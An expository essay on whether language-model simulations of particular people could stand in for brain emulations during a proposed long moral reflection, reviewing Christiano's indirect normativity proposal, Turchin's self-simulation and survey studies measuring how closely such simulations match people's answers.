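# Language-Model Simulations of Individual People as Substitutes for Brain Emulations in Long Moral Reflection

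## What would the simulations replace, and why?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given enough material about one person, it can also answer questions in that person's manner and with their apparent opinions. A simulation is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular real person, and the original is the living person it imitates. Survey researchers already build simulations to estimate how respondents would answer questions they have not been asked.

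A much more ambitious use of the simulations would be moral reflection. Some plans for humanity's long-term future call for fitting centuries of careful thought about values into months or years, and their proponents have mostly assumed that copies of human brains would do the thinking. Nobody knows how to make such copies, whereas simulations already exist, are cheap by comparison, and produce words faster than anyone talks. Whether they could do the deliberating depends largely on how much of a person's thinking is preserved when a model imitates what the person says.

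### The long reflection

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible decisions about the far future. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. They worry about decisions such as settling other star systems under a single political order, or building a very powerful AI with a fixed set of goals. Earlier generations were confident that slavery was acceptable, and the present one may be making an equally serious moral mistake. MacAskill and Ord therefore propose that humanity first reach a reasonably safe position and leave these decisions open until people have had time to think, even if that takes centuries.

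A long reflection would be hard to carry out in practice because nearly everybody would have to hold off for a very long time, and one state or company that went ahead could settle the matter for the rest. Where a society ends up after three hundred years of argument may also depend on who spoke first, or on which school of thought happened to control the universities in year forty. Doing the thinking quickly would make the pause much easier to enforce, since it would last a few months rather than a few centuries, but it would not by itself reduce this path dependence.

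### Brain emulation

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a person's mind by copying the structure and workings of their brain. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, which calls such models "digital people", points out that their owners could copy them and run them at different speeds, as with other software. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a century in about five weeks. Its designers could also make temporary copies, run them fast to work on a problem, and then let them retire at a slower speed.

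Brain emulations are attractive for moral reflection because an emulation would supposedly think as the person does. If the copy is good enough, nobody needs a theory of what makes moral reasoning go well, or of which of the person's habits of mind matter to it, because copying the brain copies all of those habits.

Brain emulation is not possible yet. Cold Takes divides the job into four parts: observing and characterising the key details of what a brain does, writing software that reproduces those details, running the software, and supplying a virtual body and surroundings good enough to live in. The first part looks the hardest. Computing power may not be much of an obstacle, and the surroundings could be quite plain, since an emulated person could do a lot just by talking, reading and typing. Neuroscientists still have much to learn. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium, an international group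 of neuroscientists, published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what the cells do with their connections.

Emulations would also raise a moral problem, because they might be conscious. Cold Takes argues that a sufficiently detailed emulation would be, using a thought experiment in which an engineer replaces a brain's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that send exactly the same signals. The person's behaviour never changes, so they never report their experience fading, and it is hard to say when it could have disappeared. If this is right, running a thousand emulated philosophers for five centuries would mean confining a thousand conscious people to the same job for all that time.

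### Christiano's proposal of 2012

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the most exact version of the plan in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an approach to giving an AI its goals. The reference entry *Indirect normativity* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of writing the values down directly. Christiano turned this idea into a definition precise enough, in principle, to put into code.

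The definition starts with high-resolution data that researchers collect about a real person's brain. It defines the person as H, the simplest program that fits the data. It specifies the simplest because endlessly many programs fit any finite record, including some that match it perfectly and then behave bizarrely. Finding H by searching through programs would take far more computing than anyone will have, but H is still well defined, just as "the first prime number with a trillion trillion digits" refers to one definite number although nobody has worked it out.

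H then gets access to T, an imaginary computer with no limits on memory or time. A formal description of an ordinary programming language with the memory limit removed would be enough to specify T. H can do anything with it. A sensible person would probably start by making their surroundings pleasant, then find company by copying themselves or emulating other people, and then spend as long as they like considering with them what ought to happen in the real world.

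*Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the final output as the virtual person's report of their own value function, a rule for scoring how good different outcomes are. Christiano's version has a simpler output, a single number U, and the AI in the real world picks whichever action leads it to expect the highest U. The action can affect U even though U's definition is already complete, because the people inside the hypothetical can use T to work out what the AI does. They can then make U high if they think the AI acts well and low if they think it acts badly.

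Most importantly for simulations, the AI never has to run any of this; it only needs to reason about how the process would come out. One can already say with some confidence, without a brain scan or an infinite computer, that U would be low if the AI tortured people. An AI that reasons as well as a human being could reach the same conclusion and act on it from the first day, refining its estimate of U as it learned more. *The formal goal is a pointer* argues that the process may even be hopelessly intractable, provided it would eventually lead to human values, since a sufficiently capable AI would see where it leads and find a smarter route there.

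So the proposal uses the emulation as a definition, and in practice it relies on predicting the emulation's output. Other predictors, including language models, could make that prediction.

A goal can be precisely defined and still be useless to the AI that has to pursue it. Suppose the designers gave the AI a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original, and told it to define H by first searching for the data that produce that fingerprint. The definition would still pick out the same person, but an AI with nothing else to go on could learn nothing about what that person would want. Raw brain scans may be nearly as opaque to an AI with modest computing power. An AI that tried to calculate U properly might also use a ruinous amount of resources.

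Christiano replied that the AI need not start from the scans. People are already good at predicting one another, and the AI could use their models of each other or simply ask them. This seems the better side of the argument to measure a language model against, because a language model is close to a collection of human predictions about humans, learned from what people have written. The brain data were supposed to guarantee that the right person was at the terminal. A predictor that works from common knowledge about people can't guarantee this, so its accuracy has to be tested.

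Christiano wrote that he did not think the scheme was "an adequate solution to the AI control problem", and claimed only that it was the first precisely specified goal he considered "not terrible". Years later he favoured a different version that relies on predictions about people living ordinary lives in the real world, partly because an AI might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried that hypothetical people in very strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions, or at least conclusions different from ours.

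The second worry deserves some weight, because the emulation against which a simulation would be judged might itself go wrong. A person alone with unlimited computing power would be strongly tempted to put the work off, perhaps beginning with some attractive company and ending in permanent artificial bliss. Loneliness or resentment might warp their judgment. They would realise quite early that they were living in a hypothetical, and might start to care more about hypothetical people than about us. Small choices in the first week could affect the course of the whole reflection.

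### What a language model does when it imitates someone

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation. All of the model's knowledge is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in tiny steps to make the predictions fit real text better. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and work through problems at length before answering.

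To predict text well, a language model has to learn a lot about the people who write it. If a document opens as a letter to the editor from a retired farmer who is angry about a bypass, some opinions, as well as some spellings, are much more likely to follow than others. Imitating a particular person uses the same ability. The builder gives the model a record of the person, made up of interviews, survey answers, writings or facts about them, and then asks a new question. The model produces the kind of answer that would plausibly follow from such a record. Builders can also fine-tune the model's weights on the person's own words. One model can run thousands of simulations this way, each with a different record, and it fills the gaps in each record from its general picture of people.

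A brain emulation copies the workings of a person's brain, which should then produce the person's behaviour, while a language-model simulation is meant to reproduce only the behaviour, or the written part of it. The football player Jerry Rice's character in a 1997 video game, which Cold Takes uses to make a different point, illustrates the difference. The character runs, catches and takes tackles as much like the real Rice as the programmers could manage, but it can't answer questions about how Rice felt about retirement. Later versions of the game improved the likeness without reproducing any of Rice's mind. Language-model simulations cover a much wider range of behaviour and can discuss retirement at length. But a close resemblance in the situations somebody has checked doesn't show that a simulation would match the person in others, and nobody has been able to check three hundred years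 of reflection, because no person has lived that long.

### How fast, and how much faster with copies

Speed is a large part of the appeal. For a rough calculation with easy arithmetic, suppose that an emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed, a language model writes 100 tokens (about 75 English words) a second, and a person speaks at 150 words a minute. The model then writes 4,500 words a minute, 30 times the rate of speech.

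At 30 times human speed, a language model would take three years and four months to produce a century of continuous talk, compared with five weeks for the emulation. Allowing for rest narrows the gap a little. A person who talked for eight hours every day would say about 2.6 billion words in a century, and a model running day and night would write that many in about thirteen months. The emulation would also need sleep, unless its designers found a way to remove that need. To match the emulation's speed, a single stream would have to produce about 3,300 tokens a second.

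Words are a poor unit for measuring thought, because people think a good deal that they never put into words, and a page of fluent text may not advance the thinking. The figure of 30 measures only how fast a simulation could produce the transcript of a deliberation, not whether the deliberation makes progress.

Running more copies could make up the difference for some purposes. A thousand simulations could examine a thousand moral questions at once, or start the same inquiry from a thousand different places to see whether they converge, which would help with path dependence. But more copies cannot make one line of thought longer in the same time, because each objection responds to an earlier argument and each revision responds to an objection. If reaching a conclusion takes ten thousand such steps, they must happen one after another, however many copies are running.

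Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction *s* of a job must be done in sequence and *N* workers share the rest, the job goes faster by a factor of 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*). With a tenth of the work in sequence, a thousand copies speed it up by a factor of 9.9, and a million copies by a factor of just under 10. More than a tenth of moral reflection may well be sequential if it takes the form its advocates hope for, in which people change their minds and then build on the change. The same limit applies to emulations, but each would start at a much higher speed.

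On these assumptions, a simulation is slower than the imagined emulation but still much faster than a living person. It needs no brain scan or breakthrough in neuroscience. It may also avoid confining a conscious being to centuries of work, although predicting someone's long train of thought well enough might require modeling the thinker so closely that the same moral concern applies. But a simulation doesn't ensure that the thinking is the person's own, as emulation was supposed to. It might write out the reflection in stages, each responding to the last, or directly guess the person's final conclusions. Either method could go wrong without anyone noticing. Christiano later discussed with other researchers whether imitating a person's conclusions requires imitating the reasoning behind them.

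## How is a particular person simulated with a language model?

To simulate a particular person, a builder first collects a record of what that person has said and written. Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford had an AI interviewer question each of their volunteers for about two hours. Public figures and people who keep diaries or save their chats leave far more material. The builder can then give the model the record with every question, use software to look up relevant passages, or train the model on the record.

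*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes a simulation that Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension and global risks, made of himself in about a month. The title comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a man who expects to die builds a model of himself to help his son. Turchin wanted a crude form of immortality rather than a moral adviser, and he openly describes what went wrong.

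### Core facts in the prompt

Turchin ranked facts about himself by how well they predict what he will do. His age, birthplace and first language predict a lot, while the name of his literature teacher at school predicts hardly anything, since he would think of her only if somebody asked. The core facts, preferably about 500, go at the start of the prompt, where the model can use all of them for every answer. Memories he recalls perhaps once a year go into a separate long-term memory file. Documents about things he no longer remembers stay out of both and are used only to find core facts he missed, because a faithful simulation should have forgotten those things too.

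By the summer of 2024, Turchin's file of core facts had grown to about 300,000 tokens. It also held a list of words to avoid, a year-by-year biography, sketches of his friends, and samples of "automatic writing", his uncensored thoughts written down. The long-term memory file, mostly fifteen years of diaries, took another 800,000 tokens. A style file held his chat logs. About thirty general rules covered how to use these files and set the scene, ideally a normal day when a friend calls. When Turchin told the simulation it had just been resurrected, its replies followed science-fiction plots and no longer showed his personality.

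All this text has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Several of the models Turchin used could take only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, so he had to shorten the core facts and leave out the memory file. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take two million, but he found it less intelligent and more forgetful. The model also has to process the whole prompt for each answer, so with a million tokens in the prompt, one reply cost about a dollar, and a day of experiments could cost $100.

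In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) used published interviews with public figures to measure how much a longer record improves a simulation. They held back each person's most recent interviews, put the questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and had other language models judge how well its answers matched the real ones. Given only the person's name, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 85.9% of multiple-choice questions about the interviews. Adding a thousand of the person's earlier answers to the prompt raised this to 89.3%. Evidently the model had learned much of the material in training or could guess it, and with an unknown person it would have to rely on guessing.

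The interviews did more to prevent contradictions. One judge found that 19.9% of replies contradicted known facts about the person when the model had only a name, and 12.4% when it had the thousand answers. Another judge found a much smaller drop, from 7.1% to 5.7%. Questions about motives and values produced the fewest contradictions, under 3.5%. This is mildly encouraging for moral reflection, but general statements about what somebody values are also hard to contradict.

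### Retrieving memories

Retrieval can be used when the record of a person is too long to fit in the model's context window. A second program converts each passage of the record into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's, and copies those passages into the prompt. Turchin compares this to human long-term memory, in which people also recall only what the situation prompts.

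Li and colleagues found that a simulation came slightly closer to what the person really said when it was given a hundred earlier answers chosen for relevance rather than at random (3.52 versus 3.38 on a five-point scale). A thousand answers in date order led to fewer contradictions than the hundred relevant ones, probably because a search by subject can miss things. For a question about assisted dying, such a search will find passages about death and doctors, but it may well miss a remark about hating to be a burden, made during an argument over a lift to the airport, that explains the person's view better.

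Turchin noticed another fault, which he calls "database-ing". The simulation would recite relevant facts in good prose, like a search engine, where a person would have acted on them. He suspected that some chatbot services were using retrieval without disclosing it, instead of reading his whole prompt.

### Reasoning about the person before answering

Under Turchin's rules, the model collects the facts that bear on the question, picks the most important, writes out the character's private thoughts, and then replies. It also rates its confidence from 1 to 10. Because the thoughts are private, the simulation can leave something out of its reply. Sometimes the character wondered in these thoughts why a particular friend was asking, and whether to tell her.

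Turchin reports no comparison of answers with and without this step, so its value is hard to judge. It adds text to each answer and brings in abilities that the original person lacks. His instructions begin by telling the model that it is a superintelligence combining the minds of Einstein, Euler and Leonardo, which is an odd instruction for imitating a particular person. He separates the simulated person from the process that computes the person, and accepts that the process may know much more. But some of that extra knowledge gets into the simulated person's answers. The simulation once traced Turchin's interest in transhumanism to events in kindergarten. He thought the explanation was sound but had never thought of it himself, so it was wrong as a prediction of what he would have said.

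### Correction by the original

The last part of the method is repeated testing and correction. Turchin asked each version about his kindergarten, his university, particular friends and particular years, along with some random questions. When it got a fact wrong, he added facts. When it sounded wrong, he added another sample of his style or a rule, such as an instruction to be less rude. Corrections are quick in plain text because he can find and change the line that caused the problem.

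He rated the result at about 70% for facts, 20% for what he calls "vibe", meaning style and personality, and close to zero for original insights. He tested originality by asking the simulation to write an interesting tweet, and the tweets were mostly banal. He was rating his own simulation, which used 2024 models, and he showed samples to only two friends. The figure for facts is probably too high, since he knew which questions people usually ask and had already written down the answers. He estimated that he had recorded about a tenth of the memories he could put into writing, 1,000 pages out of perhaps 10,000.

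Turchin also worried about his own reliability as a judge. His sense of "me or not me" weakened quickly with use, and he suspected that a person who talks to a simulation for long enough starts to talk like it, so the two could come to agree because the person had changed. A simulation of someone who has died can't be corrected by the original. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes one that only Kiriluk's friends could check, built in 2026 from 2,000 pages of his private messages and 1,300 pages of his publications.

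### Fine-tuning on the person's words

Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen examples, so that the record changes its weights and no longer has to fit in the prompt. In 2022 this was the obvious way to use a large body of writing, because GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, some three million tokens, in four passes. They then asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, which he answered briefly, and collected four answers to each question from the model. They discarded answers that were too short, one that referred to Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but did not select answers for quality.

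Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer from the five. They were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% or more that the researchers had predicted. Readers of a philosophy blog scored 48%, and people who mostly had never heard of Dennett scored 24%, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. On the question of whether a robot could have beliefs, only five experts chose Dennett's own answer, while eleven chose a generated one that sounded more like his early work. Dennett later said he wished he had added a sentence to his answer.

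For moral reflection, the model's failures matter more than its average performance. When asked whether animals can suffer, it gave one answer that compared treating an animal badly to treating a stone badly. The experts rated this answer 1.2 out of 5 for likeness to Dennett, but a reader who did not know his work could easily have taken it for his opinion, because it used the same confident first person as the good answers. The experts also could not ask follow-up questions, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues assumed that experts would have spotted the model in a real conversation.

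Later work on imitating writers has mostly looked at style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with writers trained at leading American writing programmes, all imitating well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the models had only instructions and examples in a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, the same readers had about a 74% chance of picking the AI passage as closer to the author's style. The researchers did not compare the passages with the authors' own prose.

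Prompted models still imitate ordinary people's writing style poorly. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six recent models samples of Amazon reviewers' writing and measured how closely they imitated it. Most did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by reusing sentences and phrases from the samples.

Different methods can work best for simulating a person's style and their opinions, as a small study of one volunteer showed. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulations built from over 70,000 of the volunteer's private messages, spanning more than ten years, using fine-tuning, retrieval or both. Seven friends ranked the simulated replies alongside the volunteer's real one. Fine-tuning helped most in everyday chat, where brevity and tone matter. Retrieval helped more with opinions and preferences,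 and the combinations did best overall. The friends still picked the real reply more often than any other, while five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred one of the simulations to the real person. The underlying model was small, with seven billion weights, and a larger one might have fooled more of the friends. But the gap between friends and strangers is a good reason not to trust a simulation just because it seems lifelike.

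Li and colleagues got a similar result with another small model. They compared fine-tuning it separately on each public figure's interview answers with putting a hundred of those answers in the prompt. Fine-tuning improved the match on personality traits from 74.8% to 77.8%, but contradictions rose from 13.8% to 16.6%. The increase in contradictions seems to matter more when simulating someone's views on a moral question.

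Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning at $81 per author, including the generated text, so money is not the main obstacle. *MemoryForge* (2026), which stores a simulated person's life as searchable memories, avoids fine-tuning partly because many commercial models don't allow it and because every revision of the person requires more training. Turchin chose prompts for much the same reasons, and added that nobody can see what a fine-tuned model has learned from the record.

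### Fine-tuning on other people's answers

A builder can also train one model on many people's answers, hoping it will learn how those answers relate to one another. Li and colleagues tried this with about 530,000 answers from 1,000 public figures. The shared model did worse than separately trained models on every measure, with a contradiction rate of 18.2% and a personality match of only 61.4%.

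This was a hard version of the task. The prompts contained little more than a name, so one small set of added weights had to store information about a thousand people without mixing them up. The result is weak evidence about whether a model could be trained for the different task of reading a new person's record and answering from it.

### What the record leaves out

Every method leaves gaps, which the model fills from its general picture of people. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*, a journalist questions a simulation that Park's software had built from an interview. The simulation correctly said that the family had dogs when the journalist was growing up, although the interview mentioned only dogs they have now. Asked for an embarrassing memory, it invented a college party and a fall onto a table of snacks. Park explained that without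 the real information "it will try to make its best guess."

Both answers came from the same process, and a reader cannot tell the good guess from the bad one by the wording. Turchin's simulation kept portraying him as more vulgar and aggressive than he is, apparently because of stereotypes about men of his age and nationality, even though the prompt held a book's worth of facts about him. Where the record lacks information, a simulation drifts towards the typical person of that description, and the record will usually lack information about moral questions that the original has never considered.

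A brain scan detailed enough for an emulation would contain dispositions the person has never put into words, such as a tendency to give way to whoever sounds most certain, so these would not need to be filled in. A personal record contains them only if somebody noticed them and wrote them down, or if they show in the way the person writes. People also misdescribe themselves, and Turchin advises builders to have the model treat the person's account of themselves critically.

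Written records also leave out part of a person's emotional reactions. A diary may record that its author was furious about a decision, but not how the fury would have changed what they noticed and how long they kept arguing. An emulation should reproduce the anger and its effects, whereas a language model writes a plausible description of anger and then a plausible next remark.

Much of what a brain scan would capture is common to nearly everyone, and a language model has already learned a rough version of it from text, so the record has to supply only what distinguishes the original person. The record is also in plain language, so that person can read and correct it, which nobody could do with a scan.

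The way a person learns may be the hardest thing to get from a record. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) conjectures that a person's dispositions and memories at one moment can be copied, but that the way experience changes the person will be much harder to copy. Long moral reflection would depend on that process. Turchin's diaries contain some evidence of how he changes his mind, because he changed it while he was writing them, but the model has to infer the habit from the episodes he happened to write down. A brain scan would contain the mechanism itself if it captured how the connections in his brain change as well as where they run.

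## How closely do simulations match a person's present answers?

The simplest way to test a simulation is to ask it questions the person has already answered and count the matches. Park, Zou and colleagues did this for 1,052 American adults who had talked to their AI interviewer (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024). The 2024 simulations ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For a 2026 revision, the researchers kept the same participants, rebuilt the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and added several harder comparisons.

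### Interviews, surveys and a retest

The two-hour interviews followed a script from the American Voices Project, a large interview study of life in the United States. The interviewer asked participants to tell their life story, then asked about work, money, health, the police, religion and politics. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

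The second round measured how consistently people answer the same questions. On the General Social Survey, people repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time, a figure called retest agreement. Someone who says in June that the courts are too lenient, and two weeks later that they are about right, may just have been unsure, so it would be harsh to mark a simulation down for failing to predict the change.

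The researchers put each person's record in the prompt and asked up to four questions at a time. An answer counted as correct only if it was the option the person had chosen. They scored 150 questions, after dropping 27 that nearly repeated questions in the interview script. When the prompt included survey answers, they removed the answers the model had to predict.

| Source of the predicted answers | Correct | As a share of retest agreement | Share of the gap closed |
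|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Knowing a person's age, gender, race, party and ideology added about one percentage point to the score from always giving the most common answer. The interview added another nine, and survey answers then added about three more.

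Other researchers often quote a figure of 85% for these simulations. That figure comes from the 2024 version and is the simulations' accuracy divided by retest agreement, not the share of answers they got right. The same division gives 72.8/79.5, or about 92%, for the best of the new prompted simulations, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on this scale without any knowledge of the person.

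It makes more sense to measure accuracy from 59.3%, the score from always guessing the most common answer. Retest agreement is 79.5%, which leaves a gap of 20.2 points. The simulation with both interview and survey answers closes 13.5 of those points, or about 67% of the gap. The older GPT-4o simulations built from interviews do much worse on this measure. In the revised scoring, they got 65.6% of answers right, which is about 83% of retest agreement but closes only 31% of the gap.

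A simulation's accuracy can exceed a person's retest agreement. Suppose a person would say yes to a question 80% of the time, depending on their mood and on which examples come to mind. If they answered twice, their answers would match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a simulation that always said yes would be right 80% of the time. If every question were yes-or-no and everyone wavered equally, an ideal predictor could reach about 88% accuracy when retest agreement was 79.5%, and the 67% would shrink to 46%.

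But some people will have repeated an answer because they remembered giving it, which raises retest agreement. Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency with reliability estimates from an earlier panel of the same survey, and their participants were more consistent on 108 of 131 questions. They therefore regard retest agreement as a demanding benchmark. It seems a reasonable one, as long as readers don't treat differences of a few percentage points as exact.

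### Where the matches come from

The simulations get some answers right simply because the interview states or implies them. Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and judged that a typical interview stated the person's answer to about one survey question in ten, and stated or implied it for about four in ten. For example, a man who mentions seventeen years on disability benefits implies that he has no supervisor at work. On questions where the transcript neither stated nor implied the answer, the interview simulations still did about five points better than those built from demographics.

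The interviews contained much less information about people's moral views. Participants directly stated their view on only 1% of the social and moral attitude questions, and stated or implied it on 24%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, simulations built from interviews scored 0.27 on these questions, compared with 0.62 for people's own answers when retested. Adding survey answers raised the simulations' score to 0.40. These results are considerably less encouraging than the low contradiction rate Li and colleagues found on questions of value.

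Li and colleagues left open whether a model can learn the general skill of predicting a person's answers from their record, because their shared model had little more than names to go on. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to read some of a person's interview and survey answers and predict the rest. On people who were not in the training data, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. The same model reached 62.2% when it was trained with only demographics. So a model can learn this skill, at least for questions that other people have already answered in the training data. The training data would contain no answers to a moral question that nobody has asked yet.

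A longer interview of the same kind probably wouldn't help much. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and simulations given bullet-point summaries were nearly as accurate as those given full transcripts. Either the models can't use the finer detail, or the interviews repeat the same few facts about a person.

Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. They collected the data before founding it and revised the paper afterwards. The revised paper does openly report the failures, which are worst in the economic games.

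### The economic games

In the public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. Every dollar contributed benefits the group but returns only fifty cents to the person who gave it, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. The other games test whether people share a windfall, trust a stranger with money, repay that trust, and cooperate when they could gain by cheating. For a project about moral reflection, the games are arguably more interesting than the survey, because being generous cost people money.

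Giving the model a person's interview and survey answers did not make its simulated choices in the games more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 when the model had only demographics and 0.29 when it had the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Within each game, the correlation between people's choices and their simulations' choices averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's original choices and their retest. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but only because the model gave nearly everybody the same answer.

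No interview transcript stated how the person would play the games, and Opus 5.5 found a basis for guessing in only 5.5% of cases. Without one, the simulations relied on the underlying model's default tendencies. People put 74% of their money into the common pot and sent 68% of it to a stranger in the trust game. The simulations with the fullest records put in 56% and sent 52%. With no information about anyone, Opus 5.5 chose 50% in both games.

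Park and colleagues class part of this failure as hyper-rationality, meaning that simulations behave more like the calculating agents of economic theory than people do. They measure how much closer the average simulated choice comes to the most profitable one than the average human choice does. The gap was 0.042 for simulations given demographics and 0.043 for those given the full record, while the participants' own second round differed from their first by 0.013. The term may slightly overstate the simulations' rationality, because most of the gap comes from the public goods game, where they gave about half and a purely selfish player would not. In the trust game, where sending everything was the most profitable choice, the simulations were less rational than the people by this measure.

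### Eight distortions

Individual accuracy can hide errors that show up only when one looks at all the simulations together. The revised study measures eight of them.

| Distortion | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variety of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distance between the spreads of answers (steps on the answer scale) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
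| Average correlation between answers to different questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of variation on a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Hyper-rationality in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The full record roughly halved seven of the eight but did not change hyper-rationality. The median reduction was 53.5%. Fine-tuning on interviews and surveys raised the median reduction to 69.3%, but again did not reduce hyper-rationality.

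The three rows about how attitudes fit together matter most for simulated reflection. Real people often combine views in unusual ways. Someone may want strict gun laws and strict abortion laws, distrust the courts but admire the army, and never have noticed any tension. The simulations' answers are more consistent with one another and follow left–right lines more closely. Some exaggeration is normal in any statistical predictor, because it estimates unknown answers from known ones. For comparison, the researchers trained decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, on the survey data. The trees' answers were about 1.45 times as strongly correlated with one another as people's answers were, while those from the simulations with full records were 1.74 times as strongly correlated.

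### The Columbia study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a group at Columbia Business School, reached a much more negative conclusion in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They tested digital twins, the survey-research name for simulations built from one respondent's data, and in a later version of the paper called them "funhouse mirrors". They used a public data set that Toubia, Gui and colleagues had assembled in *Twin-2K-500*, which contains detailed test results rather than life stories. More than 2,000 Americans each answered about 500 questions over four sessions, covering personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to risk and money, and classic experiments on biased judgment.

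Nineteen new studies then provided 164 outcomes to predict, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a certain job. The simulations, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions as the people they simulated. The researchers scored each answer by how close it was to the person's own, so an answer one point away on a seven-point scale received most of the credit.

Accuracy was 0.748 with the full record and 0.746 with fourteen demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. It was 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. The full record improved the correlation across people, which reflects whether the simulations put people in the right order, more than it improved accuracy. The correlation rose from 0.080 with no information to 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with the full record, which is still low.

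Simulations can rank people more accurately without getting closer to their answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulations built from demographics might predict 3 for both, while simulations built from the full record might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, but the second person now correctly scores higher than the first.

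The simulations also stayed close to the underlying model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of simulations given a person's full record differed on average by 0.252 from the person's own answers, by 0.175 from those of a model with no personal information, and by 0.132 from those of a simulation built on demographics. The five hundred answers in the record had moved the simulations only a little from a demographic stereotype. The simulations were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

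### Why the two studies disagree

The Stanford and Columbia results disagree less than the headlines suggest. People in the Columbia panel had earlier shown a retest agreement of 0.817 on other tasks. Dividing 0.748 by 0.817 gives 92%, the same ratio as for the best prompted simulations at Stanford. But on the Columbia questions, a model that knows nothing about the person already reaches 90%, so the same 92% could be reported as a success or a failure.

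The choice of measure explains part of the difference. Scoring by distance rewards safe answers near the middle, which leaves little room for a personal record to improve the score. Correlations can mislead as well. The 2024 Stanford paper correlated answers across questions within one person, which partly rewards knowing which questions get high numbers from everybody. In the economic games, this method gives 0.45 for the simulations with full records, while correlating across people within each game gives 0.11. But the measure can't explain the whole difference. Across people, the Stanford simulations reached 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers. The method used there estimates the attitudes behind the answers and so tends to give higher values, but 0.64 is still far above 0.197.

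The choice of model explains little. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 improved the Stanford simulations by about four points regardless of which record they used, so the advantage of a full record over demographics hardly changed, going from 12.1 points to 12.4. The Columbia group tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the panel's data. Their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning and with the randomness in its answers set to zero.

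The Stanford group's simulations reached 69.3% with only survey answers, practically level with interviews, so interviews alone don't explain the group's success. Accuracy seems to depend on how closely the record relates to the questions. Someone's answers to some General Social Survey questions are good evidence about their answers to others, since views on school prayer correlate with views on abortion. A personality test and probability puzzles are poor evidence about whether someone will share a particular article.

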